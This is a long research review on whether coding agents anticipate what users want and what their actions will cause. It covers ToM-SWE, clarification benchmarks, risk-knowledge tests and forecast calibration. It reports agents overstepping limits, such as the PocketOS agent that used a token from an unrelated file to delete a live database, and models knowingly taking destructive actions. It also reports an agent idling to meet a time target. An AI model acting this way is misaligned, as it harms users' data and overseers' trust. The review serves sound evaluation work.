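A program can pass every test and still not be what the user wanted. Edward Yang's January 2026 essay *The gap between a Helpful Assistant and a Senior Engineer* describes a user who asks a coding agent for a simple command-line calculator. The user will be baffled if the agent also builds automated tests, a crash reporter and a system for recording how people use the program. But if the user were planning to release the calculator to the public, leaving out the tests would be negligent. Yang argues that senior engineers use a project's circumstances to judge what it needs, including things nobody asked for, while an assistant's first duty is to follow instructions.

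Yang considers three ways to give an agent this context. The user could write it all down, but would have to do so again for every project. The agent could gather it, partly by talking to people. Or the agent could learn it on the job, as a new employee does.

Mechanize (2026) made a stronger claim in a June post on X, calling poor theory of mind "one of the main things keeping models from being good software engineers". According to the post, models can fix a specific bug they can reproduce, but they struggle to anticipate what users want. This claim needs independent support, because Mechanize builds simulated work tasks for training models and sells them to AI labs, so it profits when labs believe their models have gaps that more training could fill.

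### A second agent with a memory

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ToM-SWE*, try to supply some of the missing context automatically. Their system, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, pairs a coding agent with a second agent that only models the user. The second agent keeps three kinds of record:

- complete logs of the user's earlier sessions
- an analysis of each session, covering what the user was trying to do, how they communicated and what coding preferences they showed
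- an overall profile that combines the analyses.

A profile might describe a senior developer who wants short answers, prefers to hear all questions before the work starts, and writes tests first.

One of the paper's examples is the request "implement a web scraper", meaning a program that collects data from web pages. The request doesn't say which software library should fetch the pages, though the user may care about this. Suppose that in two earlier projects, this user told the agent to replace a library called requests with one called httpx. The system would then work like this:

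1. The coding agent sends the second agent a question about the user's preferences, together with the session so far.
2. The second agent already has the overall profile in view. It can also search or open the older records, by default up to three times, and it finds the two replacements.
3. It returns a suggestion, such as using httpx and writing the tests first, with a confidence score between 0 and 1.
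4. The coding agent adjusts its plan and writes the scraper.
5. After the session, the second agent analyses what happened and updates the profile.

In the first step, the coding agent decides for itself whether to consult the second agent. If it doesn't realise that the choice of library matters, the memory can't help. Agents with an optional simulator had the same weakness, since most seldom used it.

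### Vague requests and difficult users

Zhou and colleagues tested the system on two benchmarks that reuse the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. In Ambiguous SWE-bench, the description of each issue leaves out important details. The agent can ask a simulated user, which is a language model that has the full description. The agent has no history to consult.

Stateful SWE-bench gives each simulated user a personality and a history of 20 earlier sessions. The researchers collected 453 real coding sessions from developers who had consented, and used them to write 15 user profiles, each with its own communication style and coding preferences. One simulated user replies in fewer than 15 words, usually answers only the first of several questions, and won't answer any once the work has started. An agent can learn this from the history, and one that doesn't may waste its only chance to find out what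 is wrong with the program.

The baseline was the standard agent from OpenHands, an open platform for coding agents. In the results below, the baseline and the second agent both ran on Claude Sonnet 4. The simulated users also rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5.

| | Ambiguous issues solved | Issues with a user history solved | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands agent | 51.9% | 18.1% | 2.57 |
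| With the second agent | 63.4% | 59.7% | 3.62 |

The paper's introduction gives 57.4% and 13.5% for the benchmark with a history, but its results section and the abstract on the ICML website give the figures in the table. The two figures differ by more than 40 percentage points in both versions.

Most of that gain probably comes from the second agent helping the coding agent get information out of the simulated user, for example by advising it to ask one important question at the start. This mainly requires a model of how the user communicates. Knowing the user's coding preferences probably helps less, because the benchmark keeps the original issues' tests, which don't check whether the agent used the user's favourite library or named a branch the way the user likes.

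### Access to the history was not enough

Another version of the OpenHands agent, which could search the same history itself, solved fewer issues than the two-agent system with all three coding models that Zhou and colleagues tried. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, searching the history reduced the share of issues solved from 18.7% to 14.4%. In a smaller trial on 100 issues with Claude Sonnet 4, a single agent that handled both the coding and the user model solved about 27%.

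These comparisons show that the history alone doesn't produce the gain, but not how much of the gain comes from modelling the user. The study didn't test a second agent that gives advice without knowing anything about the user. On the ambiguous benchmark, which has no history, the second agent still raised the share of issues solved by 11.5 points, presumably by interpreting the request and suggesting what to ask. Some of the larger gain on the other benchmark may have the same cause.

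The second agent is cheap to run. On a sample of 100 issues, running it on GPT-5 nano, a very small model, added about 2 cents per session, and the system solved 38% of the issues. Running it on Claude Sonnet 4 added 17 cents to a session that otherwise cost about $1.08.

### Three weeks with developers

Zhou and colleagues also gave the system to 17 professional developers, who used it for three weeks on their own work. Over 209 sessions, it made 174 suggestions. The developers accepted 74.1% of them unchanged and another 12.1% after changing them, which gives the 86% in the paper's abstract.

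The study had no control group, and the researchers don't claim that the system made anyone more productive. Developers may accept a suggestion because it is harmless. One suggestion they found useful, "keep your code edit minimal", would suit almost any developer. A good baseline would be to offer everyone the same list of sensible suggestions and count how many they accept. Without that baseline, the 86% shows that the suggestions were rarely unwelcome, but not that they depended on knowing the particular developer.

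The confidence scores may be more useful. Among 50 suggestions the researchers examined, the successful ones typically had scores of 90–95%, while the failures often scored around 70%. If that pattern holds in a larger sample, the agent could ask the developer whenever its confidence is low.

### What users want and how they will react

ToM-SWE infers what a user wants but doesn't predict how the user will react to a change, and neither benchmark scores such a prediction. The simulated users react to the agent's work by rating it, but the agent never has to predict the rating.

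A change can fit someone's preferences and still upset them. In the office example, the colleague's profile might list a preference for clear, descriptive names, which is a reason to rename the confusing key. She may still be angry if the rename breaks her script.

*SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) comes closer to predicting reactions. It starts with a recorded session between a real user and a coding agent. Language models extract what the user wanted, what would satisfy them and what prompted each request. A simulated user then responds to a new agent that may act differently. For example, if the real user objected because the old agent saved a change to the project's history too early, the simulated user objects only if the new agent does the same.

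Across 89 sessions, another language model rated the similarity between the simulated and real replies at an average of 53.2 out of 100. The average fell to 44.9 when the simulator had to write three replies in a row. The simulator draws on the whole session, including the real replies, so neither figure measures forecasting. A forecast based only on a user's earlier sessions would presumably score lower.

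Kim and colleagues' other test is more informative. They told one agent to repeat the actions that the real user had objected to and another to avoid them, then scored both on how much of the work they completed and how many messages they needed from the simulated user. The agent that avoided the actions won 66.3% of the comparisons, counting ties as half. With three other simulators it won only 51–56%, which was not reliably better than chance. So the simulated user responds to what the agent does, at least when the real user's objection is on record. Kim and colleagues use the simulator to compare agents, but an agent could also consult one like it before acting.

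### Asking instead of inferring

The simplest way to learn about a user is to ask. In *TARS* (Todisco, Della Porta and colleagues, 2026), developers fill in a questionnaire about their expertise, role and preferred style, and a language model adapts its explanations of code to their answers. In an experiment with 18 people, participants were 26% faster with these explanations than without AI help, though the difference was not statistically significant. They rated the explanations as fitting their profiles fairly well. But nobody received unpersonalised explanations, so the experiment can't show whether the personalisation made any difference.

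A questionnaire can't cover what a user leaves out of a particular request. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, studied which questions are worth asking about such gaps. When they removed information from descriptions of software issues, a coding agent solved 23.7% of the issues, down from 43.8%. Details of the error, such as the exact message or where the program crashed, seemed to matter most, although the ranking is uncertain.

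An agent's questions also have to be ones the user can answer. Someone who reports a bug can probably say what address appears in the error message, but not which part of the program's error handling failed. Asking good questions is therefore a practical use of theory of mind, because the agent needs to predict what the user knows.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues trained a small model (8 billion parameters) to ask relevant, answerable questions. A separate agent then used the answers to fix the issue. The agent solved 36.8% of the issues, the same as when GPT-5 asked the questions, but the small model asked an average of 3.0 questions and GPT-5 asked 5.1. A simulated user gave the answers, and the researchers treated a question as answerable if the original issue contained the information, although real users may know more or less than they wrote down.

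### How well current models find out what is missing

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine recent models on 100 tasks adapted from jobs on the freelance marketplace Upwork that had each paid at least $4,000. A model received an incomplete request, could question a simulated client without limit, and then built the software with no further help. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, built software that passed all the tests for 67% of the tasks. In a separate run, it scored 87.5% on questions about what the client wanted.

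Li and colleagues also ran two of the weaker models without client contact and with the complete requirements. The table shows the share of tasks the models completed.

| Model | No questions | Questions to the client | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking the client questions helped a lot, but Luna still failed 51 tasks after doing so, compared with 25 when it had the complete requirements. So about half of its failures seem to come from requirements it didn't discover or understand, and the same is true of GLM-5.3 Flash. For these two models, Mechanize is right that understanding what the client wants is a major weakness, though building the software is about as large a problem. The balance may be different for the stronger models.

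The models rarely misunderstood what they were told. Each model later misdescribed only 3–6% of the requirements that the client had fully explained by the end of the conversation. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to be asking for the right information, as it was for o3 in the hidden version of MindGames.

Coding agents can struggle even when the user volunteers the requirements. In *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026), a simulated user starts with a vague request, inspects the agent's work and reveals more requirements over several messages. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 solved about half of 75 tasks when they had all the requirements from the start, but only about a quarter when they received them gradually.

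Technical mistakes and forgotten requirements were bigger obstacles for the models than misunderstanding the user. When Raghavendra and colleagues classified the failures of all five models they tested, the first two each made up about a third of the labels, while misunderstandings and bad assumptions made up 14%. The best models' first plans, written after only a brief description, sometimes covered more than 80% of the goals that the user had yet to mention. That counts against Mechanize's claim that models struggle to anticipate what users want, although the researchers acknowledge that the model grading the plans was generous.

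Stronger models also need less correction. *SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao et al., 2026) replayed 109 real coding sessions with seven models and a simulated user, counting each correction as 1 and each gentler hint that something was wrong as 0.2. Claude Opus 4.8 needed the least correction, averaging 1.38 per task, compared with 1.59 for Opus 4.6 and 2.17 for MiniMax-2.7, the weakest model. The correlation between the amount of correction and the share of tasks solved was −0.92. But a model that writes fewer bugs will also need fewer corrections, even if it understands users no better.

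### Agents that seldom ask

The SWE-Clar instructions required models to clarify any critical details, so the results show what models can do when told to ask. In ordinary use they ask much less. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share them. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns in its sessions. Users corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts. They also interrupted it more often than it asked them questions, and this pattern stayed stable over time.

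Agents probably ask too few questions when a request is vague. In SWE-Clar, two models completed about eight times as many tasks when they could question the client. A low rate of questions isn't necessarily a fault, though, since a request to run the tests leaves little to clarify. Many of the complaints were probably about bugs rather than misunderstandings, and the data don't show how many a question would have prevented.

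Users' expectations may be part of the reason. Yang notes that a senior engineer who takes over a large project spends the first weeks reading, talking to people and asking questions. Most users would find it strange if a coding agent asked about other teams and the company's priorities for the next six months. He concludes that even a model that could work like a senior engineer might not, because users may never ask it to.

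## Agents that know a risk and act anyway

If someone asks a language model whether it is dangerous to run a command that deletes every file on a computer, it will almost certainly say yes. In *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) found that this kind of knowledge usually didn't stop models from doing dangerous things when they worked as agents.

### A pedestrian crossing in three tests

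The researchers used ToolEmu, a test environment in which a language model imitates the tools an agent would use, such as email, bank accounts and traffic controls. Several agents attempted its 144 tasks, and the researchers kept 328 records of runs in which an agent did something risky. They turned each record into three tests.

In one record, a user asks the agent to turn on the north-south pedestrian light at Broadway and Main. The agent looks up the junction and learns that east-west traffic has a green light. It then sets the pedestrian signal to "walk", which sends people out in front of the cars. The tests approach such a record in different ways:

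- **Knowledge:** the model reads a general summary, for example that an agent switched a crossing to "walk" without making sure the traffic had stopped, and says whether this was risky.
- **Identification:** the model reads the full record, with every command and response, and says whether it was risky.
- **Execution:** the model receives the record up to the point before the risky action and continues the task itself. Another language model rates its safety from 0 to 3, and only a 3 counts as a pass.

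GPT-4o-mini answered 99.4% of the general questions correctly, but when it read the full record of the crossing, it judged the agent's actions "not risky". When it had to act, it found the junction and switched the signal to "walk" without looking at the traffic lights, even though its instructions in that run included safety guidelines.

The table shows the pass rates for seven of the nine models. The last two columns show the results of repeating the execution test, first with safety guidelines in the prompt and then with a separate check of each action.

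| Model | Knowledge | Identification | Execution | With guidelines | With a checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.7% | 88.4% | 18.3% | 55.2% | 79.6% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 98.5% | 77.1% | 25.6% | 50.0% | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 99.7% | 81.1% | 9.1% | 53.6% | 72.3% |
| GPT-4 | 99.4% | 60.4% | 18.6% | 49.1% | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.4% | 82.0% | 8.5% | 26.8% | 71.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.4% | 88.4% | 15.6% | 69.2% | 78.1% |
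| Llama-3.1-70B | 98.8% | 78.4% | 4.9% | 16.5% | 45.4% |

The real gaps are probably smaller than these figures. Every record contains a risk, so a model that always answers "risky" would get full marks on the knowledge and identification tests. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, scored 85.1% on identification, far above GPT-4. That score seems to reflect a tendency to answer "risky" more than better judgement. SimpleToM's awareness questions had the same weakness, since the right answer was always "no". The execution test is also much stricter. It requires a perfect rating in situations that the researchers selected because agents had already gone wrong in them.

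The effect of the guidelines is harder to explain away, because they contained nothing specific to the situation yet raised the average execution score from 14% to 45% across the eight models tested with them. Those models could evidently act more safely than they did by default, much as the models in SimpleToM did better after a reminder.

### Checking before acting

The checker is the same language model in a different role. Before the agent acts, the checker reads the record and the proposed action, and writes a critique if it sees a risk. The agent then proposes a different action. Because models do best with general descriptions, another step first rewrites the record as a short summary. This raised the average to 69%, and most of the gain came from a single round of critique. The agents' task performance ratings were about the same as with the guidelines.

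At the crossing, a checker without the summary step was enough to prevent an unsafe change. Its critique cited a missing junction number, a fault that doesn't appear in the record, but it also warned against changing the light without validation. GPT-4o-mini then checked the lights, found that traffic had green, and didn't change the pedestrian signal.

In another task, a user asked the agent to email a trading history to "my accountant", but the file with the accountant's address listed three addresses. Without the summary, the checker raised general privacy concerns and objected to the date range, so the agent corrected the dates and sent the email. With the summary, the checker pointed out that the user hadn't confirmed anything, and the agent asked whether it had the right address.

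*Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested a simpler remedy on the same 144 tasks with 12 models, some of them newer. Telling agents that they could quit raised their safety ratings by an average of only 0.17 on the 0–3 scale. Telling them that they must quit if they couldn't rule out harm, or needed more information, raised the ratings by an average of 0.39 and hardly affected helpfulness. With this instruction, Claude 4 Sonnet's rating rose from 1.02 to 2.23, and it quit 72% of the tasks. Since the tasks are designed to go wrong, the study can't show how much ordinary work such an agent would abandon.

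Tang and colleagues found that a model's general ability had almost no relationship to the gap between how well it identified risks and how well it avoided them. But in Bonagiri and colleagues' tests, when the prompt didn't mention quitting, GPT-5 was considerably safer than the weaker GPT-4o, scoring 1.80 to its 0.91.

### The steps that change something

Checking every step would slow an agent down. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for the steps that matter most. They separated actions that change something, such as cancelling a booking, from those that only gather information, such as searching for flights. They estimated how much each departure from the right course of action reduced the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure).

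In customer-service tasks, each additional departure in a step that changed something cut the odds of success by up to 92% for an airline and up to 96% for a shop. Departures in other steps had little or no effect. If an agent has an 80% chance of success, or odds of 4 to 1, a 92% cut reduces the odds to 0.32 to 1, or a 24% chance.

Some of this difference comes from the scoring, because these tasks mainly check whether the company's records end up correct. A wrong cancellation changes those records and an unnecessary search doesn't. But real users also care more about a wrong cancellation.

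Cuadron and colleagues' safeguard makes the agent reflect just before a step that changes something, verifies that step and clears old material from the agent's context. It increased Qwen3-Thinking's success rate by 28% on the airline tasks, 11% on the shop tasks and 7% on SWE-bench Verified. These gains are relative, so a 28% gain would raise a success rate of 50% to 64%. Claude gained 9% on the airline tasks and 7% on the shop tasks. The figures cover the whole safeguard, so they don't show how much of the gain came from reflection.

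An agent also has to find the hazard. *Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold* (Chen and Arifuzzaman) measures this separately with DiscRun-Bench, in which agents prepare messy data for analysis. In one file, each row lists all the companies in a stock index on one date. An agent that reads only the first name in each row will produce a latent failure, a normal-looking table that tracks one company instead of the whole index.

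Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, flagged 76% of the hazards that the prompt pointed out and 57% of those that the prompt didn't mention. Missing information therefore explains part of the problem, but the model still failed to flag about a quarter of the hazards it had been told about. The 76% isn't comparable with Tang and colleagues' execution scores, because flagging a hazard is easier than giving up a harmful action.

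Chen and Arifuzzaman then added software that made Haiku plan before starting and check its answer at the end. With it, Haiku flagged 74% of the unmentioned hazards and 93% of the others, and its average task score rose from 0.71 to 0.90. Planning accounted for 57% of that gain, more tolerant handling of badly formatted answers for 48%, and retrying after the final check for only 6%. These shares total more than 100% because new errors offset some of the improvement. The final check may have helped so little because Haiku read its answer without running any tests on the data. Two weaker models gained nothing from the software.

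### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. Jer Crane, the company's founder, describes what happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives the view of Railway, which hosted the database.

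The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate area for trying out changes, when it found that some login details didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, Railway's unit of storage. It found the token it needed, a kind of password for programs, in an unrelated file and used it to send Railway a single "volumeDelete" command. The volume held the live database. The deletion required no confirmation and took nine seconds.

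The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane restored a three-month-old backup, and Railway later recovered the rest of the data.

The agent could have learned most of the relevant facts before it acted:

| Fact | Could the agent have known it? |
|---|---|
| Nobody had asked it to delete anything | Yes, from the conversation |
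| It needed an explicit request for destructive commands | Yes, though the rule it later quoted mentions only git, a program that tracks versions of code |
| The deletion would be permanent | Yes, from Railway's documentation |
| The volume's backups would go too | Yes, also from the documentation |
| The volume held live data | Probably, by looking up what was using it |
| The token allowed deletions | Not easily, since Crane himself didn't know |

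The documentation plainly warned that the command "will permanently delete the volume and all its data", according to a Railway employee who quotes it in *Postgress volume lost*, a support thread about another volume deleted that month.

The two accounts disagree about whether Railway offered a way to limit what a token could do. Crane writes that it did not. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that Railway's design made it easy to create one with too much access. Both companies had reasons to blame someone else, but neither disputes what the agent did.

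### What the confession is worth

When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it gave what Crane presents as a confession. It said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging, and that it hadn't checked the volume or read the documentation. It also listed the rules it had broken.

The agent's reply is weak evidence of what it foresaw. When it replied, the agent already knew the result, and the question implied that it had done something wrong. Any language model could have written the list by comparing the rules in the agent's instructions with the record of its actions, and nothing in the reply requires access to whatever led the agent to send the command.

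Bayes' rule shows why a convincing confession may settle little. Let $H_1$ be the hypothesis that the agent never considered the danger, $H_2$ that it foresaw the danger and went ahead, and $E$ the confession:

$$\frac{P(H_1\mid E)}{P(H_2\mid E)}=\frac{P(E\mid H_1)}{P(E\mid H_2)}\times\frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}$$

Suppose an agent would write such a confession 90% of the time under $H_1$ and 85% of the time under $H_2$. Someone who thought the two equally likely before reading it should then give $H_1$ a probability of about 51%. Anything the agent wrote before sending the command would be more useful, but Crane's post doesn't include any.

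### No prediction, an ignored one or missing facts

The agent may have mistakenly believed that the volume belonged only to staging, in which case it would have had no reason to expect trouble for PocketOS's customers. Abdelwahab considers such mistakes common, because agents often misunderstand how staging and live systems differ.

That would explain the scale of the damage better than it explains the decision to delete. Nobody had asked the agent to delete even a staging volume. Knowing that the volume might be live was enough reason to check. If a check takes one minute and a mistake causes a 30-hour (1,800-minute) outage, checking is worthwhile whenever the chance of a mistake exceeds 1 in 1,800, or about 0.06%, so even an agent that was 99.9% sure should have checked.

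Neither account contains evidence that the agent expected to take down the live service, though it may have foreseen the problem and ignored it. It must have expected the command to delete a volume, since that was the command's purpose. It may have recognised that it was exceeding its instructions when it took a token from an unrelated file.

The agent most likely assumed the volume was safe to delete and didn't consider what would happen if it wasn't. This fits the behavior seen in experiments, where agents rarely check the current state before acting and most of them seldom use a simulator when they have one.

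A similar deletion earlier that year is more revealing because the agent had the crucial fact. In Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Alexey Grigorev, who runs an online course platform, describes how Claude Code deleted his live database. He was using Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud services. Terraform keeps a state file listing the services it manages, and its "destroy" command removes every service in that file.

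Grigorev wanted to add a new project to his existing setup. Claude Code advised him to keep the two separate, but he overruled it. Because the state file was on his old computer, Terraform started creating duplicates of everything. He told the agent to delete only the duplicates and not to touch the live system. While it was deleting them, he copied over an archive containing the old state file, and the agent unpacked it into the working folder. The agent then suggested running "destroy" because deleting things one by one was tedious. Grigorev agreed, without noticing that the state file in use now described his live system.

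The agent's advice at the start shows that it could anticipate trouble from mixing the projects. It had also unpacked the file itself, so it had the information. But it seems not to have realized that the same command would now do something different. Cuadron and colleagues observed a related problem in their tests, where agents increasingly acted on outdated constraints as their context grew. Grigorev doesn't blame the agent, and he missed the change too.

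Clearer instructions don't reliably prevent such failures. Fortune (2025) reported that an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a customer's live database during a freeze meant to prevent any changes.

### Newer models

Newer models still sometimes do things their developers don't want, though apparently seldom. In its *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), Anthropic says the model was the best-aligned it had trained, meaning the one that behaved most as intended, by nearly every available measure. But Anthropic also warns that the model's rare misaligned actions can be very concerning because it is so capable.

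The best evidence that a model can recognise a problem and go ahead anyway comes from Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Its researchers examined the model's internal activity and concluded that the model was aware, while acting, that these actions were transgressive. This evidence doesn't depend on what the model writes afterwards. But a model can recognise that an action breaks a rule without predicting whom it will harm. The methods are also imperfect. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of part of the April report, notes that one technique for putting internal activity into words may invent things.

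Experiments on Mythos Preview suggest that too little deliberation also contributes to destructive actions. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, another summary of that report, when researchers strengthened internal patterns associated with peace or relaxation, the model deliberated less and acted more destructively. Strengthening patterns associated with frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect. The same model may sometimes go ahead despite recognising a problem and sometimes fail to think about the consequences.

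By September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 took unauthorised steps in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, and that it took them to complete the user's task. A rate just below that would still produce almost 100 cases per million responses. Nobody seems to have run all three of Tang and colleagues' tests on a model from late 2026, so it is unclear whether the newest models now act on the risks they recognise or just make fewer mistakes of every kind.

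Agents have continued to delete data outside the laboratory. In October, an agent reportedly deleted the final cut of a season of a Swedish reality show (Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*). *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) describes a July case in which Claude Opus 5 destroyed a live database that it had mistaken for a test one, and backups restored only part of the data.

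## How to test foresight in a coding assistant

A forecast written before an action is better evidence of foresight than an apology written afterwards, because researchers can compare the forecast with what happened. ANTE checks forecasts of test results and ToM-SWE profiles users, but neither covers everything that mattered in the office example. A test that covers all of it would not be hard to build.

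### The forecast and the action

Suppose a research team has several hundred coding tasks. For each one it has a working copy of the software, the existing tests and the other programs that depend on it. The assistant works as usual until it is about to change something outside its own notes, for example by editing a shared file, deleting data or sending a message. The software that runs the assistant holds the action back and asks for three forecasts:

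1. the probability that every test that passes now will still pass
2. any other parts of the system that the action will break, with a probability for each
3. the probabilities that the user will accept the change, correct it or undo it, which must add up to 1.

The software saves the forecasts, carries out the action in the copy, runs the tests and starts every dependent program. The user then looks at the change and responds. The team lists the dependent programs in advance but hides the list from the assistant, since it would be a strong hint. Any program the assistant doesn't mention counts as a forecast of 0.

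If the assistant withdraws an action after writing its forecasts, the team should still try it in a separate copy. Otherwise the team would score only the actions the assistant considered safe, and would never learn whether the withdrawn ones would have done harm.

### The Brier score

Glenn Brier proposed a way of scoring such forecasts in 1950, for use with the weather. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecasts and the results:

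$$B=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i-o_i)^2$$

Here $f_i$ is the stated probability, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0.

Suppose 8 of 10 edits pass the tests. An assistant that says 0.8 every time has a squared error of 0.04 on each pass and 0.64 on each failure, so it scores (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64)/10, or 0.16. It knows how often edits pass but not which ones. Another assistant says 0.9 for the edits that pass and 0.3 for the two that fail, and scores (8 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.09)/10, or 0.026. Skill measures the improvement over a baseline:

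$$\text{skill}=1-\frac{B}{B_{\text{baseline}}}$$

| Forecaster | Forecast for the 8 passes | Forecast for the 2 failures | Brier score | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 0.8 (baseline) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Always certain of a pass | 1 | 1 | 0.20 | −0.25 |
| Distinguishes the two | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.026 | 0.84 |

A forecaster that always predicts a pass with complete certainty is right 80% of the time but has no skill. The baseline in this example uses the pass rate of the same ten edits, which nobody would know in advance, so a real test should use the pass rate from earlier tasks.

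The Brier score also rewards honesty. If an edit has a true chance $p$ of passing and the assistant states $c$, its expected score is:

$$p(1-p)+(c-p)^2$$

The first term comes from chance, and no forecaster can remove it. The second is zero only when the assistant states the true probability. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) uses this property to train agents to report how likely they are to succeed.

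For the user's reaction, the team adds up the squared errors for the three possible responses, so the score runs from 0 to 2. This is how the forecasts for the renamed key might turn out:

| Forecast | Stated probability | Result | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All existing tests pass | 0.95 | They pass | 0.0025 |
| The billing program stops | 0.1 | It keeps running | 0.01 |
| The colleague's script stops | Not mentioned, so 0 | It stops | 1 |
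| The user accepts, corrects or undoes the change | 0.8, 0.15, 0.05 | The user undoes it | 1.565 |

The assistant did very well on the tests but badly on everything they don't cover, so the team should report the three kinds of forecast separately.

### How well agents forecast their own success

Existing agents would start with low scores on this test. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software issues that usually require changes to several files. Before each attempt, an agent that could read the code but not run it estimated the probability that an agent using the same model would solve the issue. The last two columns compare the estimating agent's Brier score with that of a forecaster who always states the model's actual success rate.

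| Model | Issues solved | Average forecast | Brier score | Baseline | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 0.33 | 0.23 | −0.45 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 0.77 | 0.17 | −3.49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 0.34 | 0.20 | −0.73 |

Saying 50% for every task would have scored 0.25, better than any of the three models.

The forecasts contained a little information. When an issue that the model solved was paired with one that it didn't, GPT's forecast was higher for the solved issue 62% of the time, Claude's 64% and Gemini's 53%. Guessing would give 50%. With only 100 tasks, GPT's true figure could be anywhere from 50% to 75%. Four times as many tasks would roughly halve that range, so the test needs several hundred.

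Correcting overconfidence is easier than predicting which tasks will fail. A standard statistical correction almost eliminated overconfidence in GPT's forecasts about finished work, but it only rescales the numbers, so it can't identify which tasks will fail. Asking the question differently sometimes helps with that. In one task, an agent reviewed a one-line fix to a library catalogue and gave it an 85% chance of being correct, but the fix failed. Another agent, told to look for bugs first, noticed that a later step would drop the new field and gave the fix a 25% chance. Across all the tasks, this instruction made Claude and Gemini somewhat better at telling good fixes from bad ones, though the improvement could be due to chance, and it didn't help GPT.

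Other studies also find overconfidence. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that every model tested on 1,140 short Python tasks was overconfident, although newer Claude models were less so than older ones. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models forecast their success at command-line tasks. The average forecast was 13 percentage points too high for GLM-5.2 and 38 points too high for Qwen3.5-9B, a small model.

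Agents misjudge cost and time in different ways. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had eight models estimate how many tokens (the units of text that providers charge for) they would use to fix a software issue. Every model's estimates were too low, and their correlation with actual use was at most 0.39. Some of that error was unavoidable, because the most expensive of four attempts at the same issue typically used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest.

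Models tend to overestimate how long tasks will take. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) found that their estimates were 4 to 7 times the actual duration, often minutes for tasks that took seconds. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) found that forecasts from recent agents, including GPT-6 Astra, were also mostly too high. An assistant that underestimates its costs may still overestimate its running time, so a correction for one kind of forecast shouldn't be applied to another.

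Forecasts also cost money. In Bai and colleagues' study, estimating how many tokens a task would take cost about a third as much as doing the task with Claude Sonnet 4.5, less than 6% as much with GPT-5.2, and more than twice as much with two older Claude models. A test that asks for forecasts before every consequential action would need to set the same limit on how much each assistant can investigate before forecasting.

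### What the forecasts have to beat

An assistant can get a good score by recognising which tasks are hard, without foreseeing what any particular action will do. To detect this, testers should have a second copy of the same model make the same forecasts from the request text alone. Only the assistant's improvement over that copy is evidence that it learned something from the code and the action it was considering.

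Progress through a task can also be mistaken for foresight. Hathidara trained a small model to state its chance of success at every step in three text-based environments. In two of them, a formula that used only the step number and output length separated successful runs from failed ones better than the trained model did. A team can remove this advantage by running the assistant several times on each task and comparing forecasts made at the same step. In Hathidara's comparison of this kind, the trained model's forecasts identified from the start which tasks it was likely to fail, but were much less reliable at separating good attempts from bad ones at the same task.

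A different model should also forecast the result of each action, given the same code and proposed change. If it does as well as the assistant, the assistant has no special insight into its own work, and a company could use the other model as a checker. Agreement between the two would be little evidence that their forecasts are right. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, all three models made the same prediction of success or failure before execution for 87% of tasks, but they were right in only 13% of those cases.

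The assistant can also improve its score by choosing actions with predictable results, or by making its own forecasts come true. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents to work for a set time. GPT-6 Astra usually finished close to that time, but in 14 of 158 runs they reviewed, it appeared to finish the work early and then slept. The share of tasks completed should therefore appear beside every forecasting score.

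### Adding and removing a hazard

Asking the assistant for a forecast may prompt foresight it wouldn't otherwise show, as the hazard checks did in the kitchen study. So the team should leave the questions out of a random half of the runs and compare how often the assistant breaks something with and without them.

Little evidence shows how large the difference would be. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026), asking models how confident they were didn't change their accuracy on eight sets of questions. But those models only answered questions, and an agent that has to predict whether a program will break may look for one that will. In the same study, praise, criticism and even irrelevant remarks in the prompt raised the models' reported confidence, so the wording must be identical in every run.

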